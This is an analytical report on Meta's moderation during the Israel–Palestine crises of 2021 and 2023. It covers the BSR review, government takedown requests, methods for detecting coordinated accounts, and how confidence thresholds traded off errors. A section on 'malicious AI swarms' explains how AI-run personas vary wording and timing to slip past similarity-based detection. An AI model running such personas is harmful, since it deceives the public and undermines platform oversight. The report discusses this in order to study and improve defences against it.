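Some questions about enforcement could be answered from Meta's internal records but not from screenshots. In September 2021, the Oversight Board recommended that an independent body examine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which reviewed the events of May 2021 and published its findings in September 2022. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, and examined enforcement data and individual removals.

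The review is the closest thing to an outside audit of Meta's enforcement in that crisis, although its disclaimer says it "should not be considered an audit". BSR relied on information from Meta and published no error rates because the data were not good enough for formal disclosure. It also had no reliable count of how many posts in Israel and Palestine actually broke the rules.

Its central finding was that Meta enforced its rules differently in Arabic and Hebrew. Relative to the number of speakers, Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic, and its software flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Meta probably left up more Hebrew posts that broke its rules, because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. It also wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts and left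 up some incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.

Three weaknesses probably made enforcement in Arabic less accurate. The classifiers were likely worse at Palestinian Arabic than at more common dialects. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Those reviewers' decisions became training data, so the classifiers probably learned their mistakes. On peak days, cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta did not have enough reviewers in either language.

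A wrongful removal could also affect a user's later posts. BSR found that people had accumulated false strikes, which made their accounts harder to find or their posts less visible. The strikes stayed on the accounts of anyone who did not appeal. A journalist whose post was wrongly removed in the first days of the crisis could therefore have had a smaller audience for the rest of it.

BSR found no evidence that Meta deliberately treated people differently because of their ethnicity, religion or nationality. It did find unintentional bias, in which apparently neutral rules and systems affect some people more than others.

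The figures behind this conclusion adjust for the number of speakers of each language, but not for how much they post. If Meta wrongly removed one post in every 1,000 in both languages, and Arabic speakers posted five times as often during the crisis, they would have five times as many wrongful removals per person even though the software was equally accurate in both languages. BSR also had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. It therefore has better evidence that Arabic speakers bore more of the mistakes than it has of how much less accurate the software was in Arabic.

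### The #AlAqsa block

On 7 May 2021 Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, during prayers. Within days, users found that Instagram was hiding results for #AlAqsa. Meta at first blamed an automated software error.

BSR traced the block to an employee of one of Meta's contractors, who had added #AlAqsa to a list of hashtags for the software to block. The employee had been copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included an armed group called the Al Aqsa Brigade.

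To a user, this looked just like the #blacklivesmatter failure of 2020, but no surge filter was involved, and a higher confidence threshold would not have prevented it. A second person checking new entries might have prevented it. Meta had called the problem a software error, and only a reviewer with access to its staff established that a contractor's mistake had caused it.

### What Meta changed

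BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta responded in September 2022 that contractors now had to send proposed keywords to internal experts for approval, and that it had launched a Hebrew classifier. A year later Meta (2023) said it knew of no comparable blocklist errors since the change. It also began blocking Facebook users from posting at the seventh strike instead of the second, so a few false strikes alone would no longer stop someone from posting.

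Changes to the rules on dangerous organisations took longer. Meta (2024) said in its next update that it had replaced its ban on "praise" with a ban on "glorification", because people had told it the old definition was too broad. It still removes unclear references to the most serious violent events and ideologies on its list, but no longer adds a strike for them. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, it began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect.

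In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it had already met before the review. It was taking no further action on four others. These included giving more specific explanations when it issues strikes, which it had put aside for higher priorities, and counting hate speech separately for each targeted group. Meta expects dialect routing to reduce errors but gives no figures on whether it has.

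Meta's record on the Hebrew classifier is a reason for caution when it labels a recommendation "implemented". It had marked the classifier recommendation complete by September 2023. Soon after 7 October, according to the Middle East Institute, the company admitted internally that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data. A later news story based on internal documents, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for enforcement in Hebrew. Meta said it had several other ways to check accuracy, including Hebrew-speaking auditors. But it will struggle to tell whether the gap has closed unless it measures both languages the same way.

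### Four rival explanations

All three projects found that Meta removed or hid content an ordinary reader would consider harmless, and often told the author little or nothing. They differ on who is most affected. The complaints came mainly from English-speaking supporters of Palestinians, the test accounts had trouble with images of war whichever side they followed, and the internal review found a heavier burden on Arabic speakers. Each of four possible explanations fits some of this evidence better than the others do.

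If pro-Palestinian users posted far more than anyone else in October 2023, random error would have affected far more of their posts, even if the software was equally accurate for everyone. The test accounts showed no effect of ideology, which is consistent with this explanation. But chance alone would not explain why Meta flagged Arabic at a much higher rate than Hebrew, or why several users had the same photograph removed for the same absurd reason.

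**Uneven language quality** best explains the difference between Arabic and Hebrew, because the internal review found a missing classifier, missing staff and likely problems with dialect. It can't explain most of the 2023 complaints, which were about posts in English, such as a comment that said "Ceasefire Now". Better dialect routing would not have helped with those, and English is presumably the language in which Meta's systems have the most training data.

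Meta's broad rules on dangerous organisations can affect people in any language. Its list of banned groups and individuals relies heavily on US terrorist designations, and BSR points out that such lists focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and organisations. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians also had more reason than most people to mention a banned group in everyday political talk. Violations also brought unusually heavy penalties.

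Human Rights Watch found hundreds of cases in which Meta acted against neutral mentions of Hamas. Meta's rules allowed neutral discussion but required reviewers to remove a post if the author's intention was unclear, so some of these removals were false positives and others followed the rule. In one case, Instagram removed a Story by user Nabeel Shah, who had shared casualty figures and called Hamas "the excuse, not the reason" for Israel's actions. Meta later told The Markup that it had removed the Story by mistake. The rules do not explain why Meta labelled slogans as spam or a photograph of clothed bodies as nudity.

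**Government requests.** Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to remove posts under the platforms' own rules, so it doesn't need a court order. Human Rights Watch reports that the unit made 5,990 requests in 2021, about 90% of them to Facebook and Instagram, and that platforms complied with 82%. That year, Meta reported restricting only 291 items in Israel under local law. In roughly the first five weeks after 7 October 2023, the unit sent another 9,500 requests, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and an Israeli official said platforms complied with 94%.

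Human Rights Watch adds that platforms' overall compliance had not fallen below 77% since the State Attorney's Office began reporting on the unit's work. But a compliance rate doesn't show how many of the posts deserved removal. Israeli officials had good reason to report posts that celebrated killings or called for more.

Requests on this scale could explain many removals, particularly under the rules on terrorism and incitement. If Meta added a reported post to a matching bank, its software would also remove copies that no official had seen. Requests are less likely to have caused the spam removals, because an official would have little reason to report thousands of two-word comments one at a time, and Instagram was deleting some of them almost as soon as they appeared. The lower thresholds Meta introduced in parts of the region after 7 October are another possible cause of the wider rise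 in removals.

None of the three projects could trace an individual removal to an official's request, because Meta does not tell users when a government has reported their post for breaking Meta's rules. Meta promised in 2021 to publish the number of such requests and what it did about them. In December 2025 it said it was still building the systems to count them.

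## Whether software can tell a movement from a manufactured campaign

Platforms could avoid many of these mistakes if their software could distinguish a real movement from a campaign that one operator runs through fake accounts. Research on the problem sped up after 2018, when Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey by Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024, since updated), reviews 125 papers. Researchers can now search millions of posts and identify accounts that act alike, but determining whether those accounts are fake is a separate and harder task.

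### How researchers look for coordination

Most of the methods follow roughly the same steps, as Facebook's SynchroTrap did:

1. Choose a shared action, such as posting the same link, hashtag, text or image.
2. Choose a time window. Two accounts match if both take the action within, say, five minutes of each other.
3. Link the accounts that match. The more often they match, the stronger the link.
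4. Drop every link weaker than a chosen cut-off.
5. Look for clusters among the accounts that remain.

The accounts don't have to follow or mention one another, so the method can connect fake accounts that their operator has kept apart. But the results depend heavily on the researcher's choices. The time windows in the surveyed papers range from one second to 11 days, and Mannocci and colleagues say researchers typically choose cut-offs arbitrarily.

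In an invented example, five accounts post the same three links on the afternoon of a march. Two are fake accounts run by one operator, and two belong to volunteers in the same group chat.

| Account | Petition | Route map | Legal-aid page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake account 1 | 12:00 | 1:00 | 2:00 |
| Fake account 2 | 12:01 | 1:01 | 2:01 |
| Volunteer 1 | 12:03 | 1:04 | 2:20 |
| Volunteer 2 | 12:07 | 1:07 | 2:23 |
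| Passer-by | 12:40 | 1:45 | 2:26 |

The next table shows which accounts end up in a cluster.

| Window | At least one match | At least two matches | Three matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | All five | All five | All five |
| Five minutes | All five | The fake accounts and the volunteers, in one cluster | The fake accounts and the volunteers, in separate clusters |
| One minute | The fake accounts | The fake accounts | The fake accounts |

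With a five-minute window and a cut-off of one match, a single coincidence with a volunteer puts the passer-by in the fake accounts' cluster. The one-minute window gives the right answer only because this operator is careless. If the fake accounts posted ten minutes apart and the volunteers scheduled their posts for half past each hour, the one-minute window would flag only the volunteers.

Researchers can reduce coincidental matches by requiring more than one kind of match. Magelinski and colleagues found that hashtags alone strongly connected some users who held opposing views, so they also looked for accounts that shared a combination, such as the same hashtag and the same link. But Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* that a method that requires a match on every type of action may find only the most tightly coordinated accounts. Those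 accounts could belong to a botnet or to a well-organized campaign office.

### What a cluster can't show

The survey treats authenticity and harm as separate questions, and a coordinated group can have any combination of the two. State-backed trolls are inauthentic and harmful, but an openly racist group can be authentic and harmful. Mannocci and colleagues class Arab Spring participants who hid their identities from their governments as inauthentic but largely harmless. It is risky for a platform to adopt that use of "inauthentic", because a dissident hiding their name and a paid troll hiding their employer may post with identical timing.

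Researchers also lack an agreed baseline for how often unconnected people would match by chance. This matters most during a protest, when chance matches are common. Researchers often don't know which accounts were coordinated, so they can't easily check their results. Some have assumed that the groups they detected were malicious.

Even people who coordinate to deceive someone may not meet a platform's definition of inauthentic behaviour. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancel, which misled the campaign about expected attendance and left many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users.

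An investigation can also show that accounts are coordinated without showing who is responsible. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified two networks of pro-Iranian accounts on X whose war propaganda gained a billion views. It had no further evidence that either network was state-backed and could not tell whether the motive was money or ideology.

### Real campaigns in the data

Magelinski and colleagues tested their method on tweets that about 3.6 million users posted from April to June 2020. They were studying the Reopen America protests against Covid-19 restrictions, but search terms such as "reopen" and "liberate" also brought in unrelated campaigns. Several of the clearest clusters belonged to people coordinating openly.

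One group consisted of supporters of a Greenpeace-backed plastics petition who were sending it to Mexico's senate and its members. A search for shared hashtags and mentions found a dense cluster of people addressing Prime Minister Narendra Modi, other officials and news outlets because they wanted Indian tax inspectors to be able to transfer between offices. The method also found the Australian broadcaster 7News, whose local accounts tweet the same stories at the same time.

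The researchers reasonably count these clusters as successes, since they were looking for coordination. But a platform that treated coordination as a sign of spam would have wrongly flagged the petitioners and the tax inspectors. The study doesn't estimate what share of coordinated accounts belong to genuine campaigns, so it shows that this mistake is possible, but not how common it would be.

The Reopen protests were harder to interpret. Magelinski and colleagues examined three suspicious accounts, which concentrated on Michigan, Minnesota and North Carolina and used the same hashtags at very similar times. All three wrote original posts and had genuine exchanges with other users, so a bot detector would not have flagged them. The researchers accept that the three may never have worked together, but say their impact was similar either way because they pushed similar messages at similar times.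 Supporters of any popular cause do the same, so this is a poor reason for suspicion.

### The case for looking only at automation

Software that finds coordinated accounts can also find organisers. In the Mexican petition's network, a few of the coordinating accounts belonged to key campaign leaders. The researchers hid the account names, but a police force using the same software would have no reason to hide them. Magelinski and colleagues cite research showing that authorities have used social media to disrupt protests, including by arresting important organisers in advance. They argue that unrestricted detection would give governments still more power over the public, and that minority communities could suffer most.

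They propose looking only for automated coordination. People expect a popular tweet to be popular with other people, so someone who uses automated accounts to promote it is misleading them. Detecting those accounts takes power from whoever controls them and gives it to ordinary users. The argument is that genuine organisers should be fairly safe, because they rely on personal outreach and are unlikely to automate their messages.

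The researchers also want clear rules, consistent and transparent enforcement, a right of appeal and human checks on the software. Appeals are particularly important because an opponent can frame an account by building a network of bots around it. Someone who wanted to discredit a petition could have a few hundred bots share its link seconds after each of the organiser's posts.

The short time window in Magelinski and colleagues' method is a weaker safeguard than they suggest. They say a longer window requires so many more comparisons that nobody can easily adapt the method to find looser, more human coordination. But an ordinary server could compare every pair among 100,000 posts, about five billion comparisons, in minutes, and other researchers already use windows of days.

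The claim that organisers are unlikely to automate was already doubtful in 2021. Two strangers can post within five minutes of each other without a bot if a campaign has told both to post at noon. The tax inspectors' supporters may have coordinated their posts this way. Campaigns with no covert purpose also have good reasons to use scheduling software, which can publish a queued post at a chosen minute.

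AI tools weaken the claim further. According to Meta, a reading tool that used Claude triggered the No Kings suspension. There seems to be no good count of how many organisers use such tools, so this one case can't show that automation has become normal. But a campaign could offer its supporters an assistant that drafts a message in their own language and posts it at an agreed time. The supporters would all be real people who had consented, but their accounts would look synchronised and automated.

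*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that personal AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency take part in public life, as long as the tools disclose what they are and don't impersonate anyone. Deception is a better test than automation, and it is closer to Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. But deception is much harder for software to measure than the interval between two posts.

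### Manipulation during the same crises

Platforms can't respond to these difficulties by ignoring coordination, because governments and their supporters also post during protests. In June 2026 the Oversight Board took up two Instagram posts that supported Iran's security forces. According to the Board's *Potential State-Backed Influence Campaigns Under Scrutiny in Iran Case*, both accounts were less than two months old when they posted and had usernames containing a code associated with a pro-Iranian hacking group.

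One post, a January 2026 video with over 6,000 views, showed what appeared to be a convoy of security personnel on motorcycles. Its caption was a pledge to sacrifice "until our last breath" for the country and the regime, and its hashtags included #Protest and #Unrest. Around that time, Iranian security forces were carrying out mass killings of protesters, with reported death tolls from 5,000 to more than 20,000. The other post, an image of a man in military-style clothing with a threatening message, had more than 140,000 views, but it dates from June 2025, six months before these protests began.

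Several users reported two pro-Iranian government posts, but Meta left both up. The user who appealed called them "coercive propaganda" that implicitly threatened dissidents. Meta's *Pro-Iranian Government Posts* (2026) says they did not break the company's misinformation policy. That judgement is about the posts' content and doesn't settle whether the accounts were part of a covert operation. There appears to have been no ruling on the appeal by early December 2026.

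If the posts did come from a state operation, Meta's decision was a false negative. But the signals the Board lists are also common in real movements. Protesters open new accounts, and supporters of a cause often put a shared symbol or slogan in their usernames. An admirer or an impostor could have copied the hacking group's code. The code and the accounts' ages were good reasons to investigate, but not enough to justify removing the accounts automatically.

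In another case, the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* criticised Meta for missing "clear engagement abuse signals" from a page during an armed conflict, even though the company had assigned extra resources to the crisis. Meta investigated the accounts behind the page only after the Board asked about them. A platform that became too cautious about acting on behavioural evidence would miss more cases like this.

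Some covert operators pose as activists, which makes it more likely that enforcement will remove real activists or miss impostors. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network of 48 accounts, pages and groups aimed at several African countries. Its operators posed as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates, put activist symbols over profile pictures of local people, and posted in real activists' Facebook groups. Software that groups accounts by what they share could therefore put the impostors and the activists in one cluster.

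The 35 accounts in a second Iranian network posed as American activists, students and graphic designers and had about 79,400 followers on Instagram. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta shared information about this network with US law enforcement. That is sensible for a foreign operation, but if Meta mistook a domestic protest group for one, it would give the authorities a list of the group's members.

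### Personas run by AI

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep persistent identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human oversight. The accounts could each use different slang and post at different times of day. They could "like" one another's posts to make a view seem widely held.

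This threatens any method that relies on similarity. In the earlier example, volunteers copied a 20-word appeal and changed only the street name, so any two versions had a similarity of about 0.9. If two AI personas rewrote the appeal and kept only six of its words, their versions would share six of 34 distinct words, a similarity of about 0.18. A filter set at 0.85 would catch the volunteers and miss the personas. Looser wording and timing in a swarm would not by themselves cause more false positives, but a platform might respond by lowering its cut-offs. On a protest day, the resulting mistakes would far outnumber the extra fake accounts caught.

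Schroeder and colleagues recognise that genuine grassroots activity is often bursty and hard to distinguish from malicious coordination. They also expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real mobilisation. If that succeeds, a better description of how movements behave will help attackers as well as platforms. The paper proposes letting users hide posts with a high "swarm-likelihood" score. This is milder than suspension, but a movement with a wrongly high score could lose much of its audience without knowing why.

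It is still unclear how close operators are to running fully autonomous AI swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African countries, says that the components already exist but that nobody has shown them to be in wide use as fully autonomous swarms. It also warns that a large volume of AI-written political content does not necessarily come from a swarm.

Generative AI is now routine in covert campaigns. Meta found some use of it in every covert influence network in its report, sometimes for something as basic as a profile photograph. One commercial operation based in Israel used 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and had clusters of automated accounts write comments that fitted the posts they replied to.

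Meta says that behavioural detection still works against AI-assisted networks because operators have difficulty disguising every technical and behavioural trace, even with AI. The takedowns show that some of these networks remain detectable, but the report can only describe the networks Meta found, not those that stayed hidden. Meta found one of them through information from OpenAI.

### Signals that might help

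Account history is useful if a platform looks beyond the account's age. A Russian network aimed at Hungary created some of its pages months in advance, posted legitimate news on them, and then renamed them simultaneously just before its campaign. The pages' age would have made them look trustworthy, but software could look for suspicious patterns such as simultaneous renaming. The Record reported in 2026 that Meta also found an Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages, partly through links to earlier operations. Newcomers have no history, however, and dissidents who have had to abandon an old account lose theirs. A platform can limit the harm by letting a long and varied record protect an account, without treating the absence of one as evidence of abuse.

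Varied wording was once a reasonable sign that posts came from different people. AI has made it easy to vary wording, while protesters still repeat their slogans word for word, so judging posts by their variety may now give the wrong answer. Copied text can still help software catch some campaigns, such as one network in Meta's report that posted identical narratives from different accounts in quick succession. But a rule that favours original wording penalises people who use a template because they aren't confident writers.

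A network's growth may be harder to fake than its wording. A movement usually recruits through existing friendships and local groups, while an operator may have to attach invented people to a community from outside. But genuine networks don't all have the same shape. In the study by Magelinski and colleagues, the plastics campaign had obvious hubs and the tax inspectors' campaign had none, and both appear to have been genuine. Schroeder and colleagues also expect AI agents to map communities and win followers inside them. To measure growth, a platform has to record who brought whom into a movement. Anonymous organisers have good reason to fear that record, since a government might demand it or a hacker might steal it.

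Checking that each account belongs to a real person would make it more expensive to run a thousand personas, but the value of the check depends on the method. One Russian network in Meta's report registered with phone numbers that matched its personas' supposed locations, so verification by text message would not have stopped it. Identity documents are harder to obtain in bulk, but some people don't have one, and a dissident may be afraid to show one to a company that must answer official requests. Verification also doesn't reveal who writes the posts, because a verified person can hand the account to an AI model or rent it to an operator.

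A platform could avoid the worst of these harms by letting unverified accounts post freely and asking for verification only before it recommends their posts widely. Anonymous protesters would stay online, but fewer strangers would see what they filmed.

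## What happened when platforms moved their thresholds

If software can't reliably distinguish a real movement from a manufactured one, a platform has to decide how high to set the confidence threshold for automated enforcement. In October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for Israel and the Palestinian territories, so its software acted on weaker evidence. In January 2025, it announced that it would raise its thresholds. Both changes mainly affected classifiers for hateful, violent or abusive posts rather than spam filters, but they are the nearest thing to an experiment on how thresholds affect mistakes. Their effects are hard to isolate because Meta changed many other things in the same weeks, and it has published error figures only for the later change.

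### Instagram comments in October 2023

After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and Meta's managers tightened the automatic filters. When the comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories, they tightened the filters again, but only there. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and a colleague, 2023), a Wall Street Journal story, reported this two weeks after the attack. Ynetnews' summary of the story, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, gives the thresholds. The software had needed to be 80% certain that a comment broke the rules before hiding it. Meta lowered this to 40%, which brought results it was happy with in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, and then to 25% for Palestinians.

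Meta lowered its threshold for comments from Palestinians. A spokesperson said that more of these comments were breaking the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. Members of an internal forum for Muslim employees objected. According to *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, by the BBC, which saw leaked documents, an engineer also worried that the change could be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the change to the BBC and called it a necessary response to a spike in hateful content.

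These percentages imply a judgement about which mistakes matter more. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is hateful, *H* the harm of leaving a hateful comment visible and *L* the harm of hiding a legitimate one. Hiding the comment does more good than harm when:

**p × H > (1 − p) × L**

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so H/L = (1 − p)/p.

| Threshold | Legitimate comments among 100 that score exactly this | What the threshold implies |
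|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | Hiding a legitimate comment is four times as bad as leaving a hateful one |
| 40% | 60 | Leaving a hateful comment is one and a half times as bad as hiding a legitimate one |
| 25% | 75 | Leaving a hateful comment is three times as bad |

The table is accurate only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and classifier scores often aren't. It also covers only comments right at the threshold, and many hidden comments would have scored much higher. But the additional comments hidden by each cut to the threshold are the doubtful ones. If 10,000 Palestinian comments had scored between 25% and 40%, with an average of 32%, the second cut would have hidden about 3,200 hateful comments and 6,800 legitimate ones. Someone could reasonably accept that trade-off in the week after a massacre.

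A separate threshold for one population is harder to justify. Meta was trying to equalise how much hate got through, and if people in one place post more hateful comments, a uniform threshold will let more of them through there. But equalising it meant hiding legitimate Palestinian comments on weaker evidence than Meta required for Israeli ones. Meta also set its lowest threshold where its software was probably least accurate, since BSR had reported a year earlier that the software was weak in Palestinian Arabic.

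Meta could have checked the result with little work by having speakers of the dialect label a random sample of 1,000 comments scoring between 25% and 40%. This would have measured the share of mistakes to within about three percentage points, but Meta has not published any such check.

### Posts from Israel and Gaza

Separately, Meta lowered the thresholds at which its software removed posts. The Oversight Board says this affected four policies, on violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. Reuters' *Meta says it’s stepping up misinformation enforcement during Israel-Hamas war* (2023) reports that Meta also lowered the threshold at which it stopped its systems from amplifying "potentially violating and borderline content".

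Meta had strong reasons to accept more wrongful removals. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad broadcast videos of hostages during the first week, and many people feared they would livestream torture or executions next. Hamas supporters were leaving taunts about the dead and the kidnapped under Israelis' posts. Meta also had limited capacity for human review. A platform can restore a wrongly removed post, but it cannot undo the effect of a call to violence that thousands have already read. In a letter to United Nations experts, Meta (2024) said the right to life and security had guided its response, along with freedom of expression, and acknowledged that emergency measures can limit "harmless or even helpful content".

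The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions of this kind, but thought the justification had weakened by the second week of November. By then, terrorists were no longer broadcasting atrocities, and Gaza's residents were among the few people who could report on the war there. Meta still had not restored the old thresholds on 11 December, 65 days after the attack.

### The hospital video and the hostage video

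The Oversight Board used a new fast-track procedure to review two removals from these weeks and overturned both. One of the decisions, *Al-Shifa Hospital*, concerns an Instagram video of injured and apparently dead people, some of them children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. A classifier removed the video as violent and graphic content. Meta's software rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. Nobody at Meta appears to have looked at the video until the Board selected the case.

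Meta then said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which would have broken the rule. Even if it did, Meta added, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness. The removal was therefore a false positive by Meta's own standards. The Board thought the lower threshold "may have" made such errors more likely. But if the classifier was as confident as Meta said, the video might have scored above the old threshold too. The case is better evidence against letting software decide an appeal from its own earlier score, because reusing that score can only confirm the original decision.

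The second removal did not involve a threshold. According to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, a Facebook user posted a video from 7 October of a woman pleading with her kidnappers, with a caption urging people to understand the horror of that day. Meta's rules banned images of visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even in posts condemning it, so Meta had put the footage in a matching bank, and its software removed the post as intended. The Board agreed with the ban at first because it protected the hostages' dignity and safety.

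Then the hostages' families began sharing such videos to campaign for their release. Around 20 October Meta started to allow the footage behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on its cross-check lists, because it was unsure it had enough reviewers to cover everyone. It extended the exception to all accounts on 16 November, for new posts only, and did not announce it until 5 December. For almost four weeks, hostages' relatives whose accounts were not listed could not post videos that listed accounts could. The Board found a staged introduction reasonable in principle but said Meta had taken too long. It also objected that Meta had always described cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes, not as a set of looser rules for some users.

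### Removals without strikes

Meta expected its emergency measures to affect some people unfairly, so it limited the consequences. When it removed a post for matching an item in a bank of banned content, it did not add a strike to the user's account. Someone who shared the same banned hostage video in seven groups would lose all seven posts but keep their account.

The Board called the measure reasonable and helpful, but not sufficient, because the posts were still removed. It is also unclear which removals the measure covered. The Board describes it as applying to matching banks, while Meta, in its letter to the UN experts, describes it as applying to some policy areas, such as the most graphic violent content. A statement from October 2023, reprinted as Daily News Egypt's *Meta’s Community Safety Efforts*, specifies only "for some violations". If the Board's description is right, posts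 that classifiers removed under the lower thresholds could still lead to a strike, even though those removals were more likely to be mistaken than removals of posts matching a known video.

Meta has not published how many strikes it withheld or how many suspensions this prevented. It does count strikes removed under another programme, in which users take a short course on the rules after a first minor violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) say that this programme had removed more than two million strikes. To measure the 2023 policy, Meta could compare how many people lost their accounts with how many would have lost them if every content removal had led to a strike. It would also need to check whether people who escaped a strike went on to post more banned material, since the main argument against withholding strikes is that they will.

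### What else changed in those weeks

Several dramatic figures from October 2023 are easily mistaken for results of the lower thresholds. In the first three days after the attack, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in Hebrew and Arabic. JURIST's *Meta announces measures to curb disinformation and violence amid renewed Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023) mentions a sevenfold rise in removals compared with the previous two months, but these were under the dangerous organisations policy, which is not one of the four policies whose thresholds Meta lowered. People were also posting far more violent material, so removals would have risen anyway.

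The BBC compared engagement (comments, reactions and shares) on news organisations' Facebook pages in the year before the attack and the year after. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian outlets, rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones, and almost doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. The increase for the other Arabic-language outlets makes it unlikely that language alone explains the Palestinian decline. If the Palestinian pages had kept pace with those outlets, they would have had almost nine times the engagement they got. Meta told the BBC that pages posting exclusively about the war were more likely to be affected.

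This is good evidence that something happened specifically to Palestinian news pages, but not that a threshold caused it. The 80%, 40% and 25% figures applied to comments on Instagram, while the BBC measured pages on Facebook. During the same period, Meta restricted who could comment on new public posts by people in the region, stopped showing the first comments under posts in Feed, blocked some hashtags from search and limited recommendations of political content. Meta reported in its 2024 update on the BSR recommendations that it also changed how it routed Arabic posts and added Hebrew moderation.

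Another change went in the opposite direction. Meta told the UN experts that it had temporarily loosened some of its anti-spam rate limits after a large spike in use, to reduce the risk of restricting legitimate users. This remedy suits a protest day, when many legitimate users post more than usual. Yet spam was the reason Meta gave most often in the complaints that Human Rights Watch collected that autumn. Perhaps the looser limits did not apply to the filter that removed repeated slogans, or perhaps there would have been even more complaints if Meta had not loosened them. Meta did not say which limits it had changed, by how much or with what result.

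It is also unclear how long the lower thresholds lasted. By December 2024, Meta had told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes from the start of the war, but it did not say when it had done so. The Oversight Board missed a chance to find out because it attached no recommendations to its two decisions. According to PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*, Meta gave the lack of recommendations as the reason there would be no further updates on the case.

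### Higher thresholds from January 2025

Meta announced the opposite change in January 2025 under the title "More Speech, Fewer Mistakes". For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user's report before acting. Zuckerberg described the change as a trade-off in which "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in exchange for removing fewer innocent people's posts.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimate that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of items a day, one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, the number of mistakes in the United States had halved. Meta attributes this to raising thresholds, turning off automated systems that were making too many mistakes, giving other classifiers more signals and sometimes requiring more than one layer of review before a removal. The effect of the higher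 thresholds alone is therefore unknown.

The table shows Meta's later figures for mistakes alongside its prevalence estimates for violent and graphic content on Facebook. Prevalence is the share of views that go to rule-breaking content.

| Period | Mistakes | Area covered | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals, leaving out large-scale spam | Not specified | 0.06–0.07% |
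| First quarter of 2025 | Half as many as in the previous quarter | United States | About 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Down by more than 75% a week since the effort began | United States | Rose, because of changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Worldwide | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | Worldwide | 0.15–0.16% |
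| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | Worldwide | 0.20–0.21% |

A platform that halves its removals also halves its mistakes if its accuracy stays the same. The Lebanese digital rights organisation SMEX argues that the first drop in mistakes was partly a by-product of looking for fewer violations. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, while action against bullying fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million.

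If the US error rate fell from 15% of removals to 9%, Meta would also have had to cut removals by about 58% to reduce the number of mistakes by three-quarters. People whose posts stayed up as a result would still benefit, whether Meta had improved its classifier or switched it off. Appeals and restored posts also fell in early 2025, which is consistent with Meta's claim but would also follow from fewer removals.

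### What Meta counts as a mistake

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples its enforcement actions and has people label each item as breaking the rules or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The labelers apply Meta's rules, so removing a neutral post about a banned group would count as correct if the rules required it. The measure covers most, but not all, enforcement against content.

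Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) counts only mistakes on items of content, so it would not include the No Kings suspension unless Meta also removed individual posts. It would also leave out the wrongful account bans that Constantin reported in July 2026. It might not count a comment hidden at 25% certainty either, because hiding is a milder action than removal.

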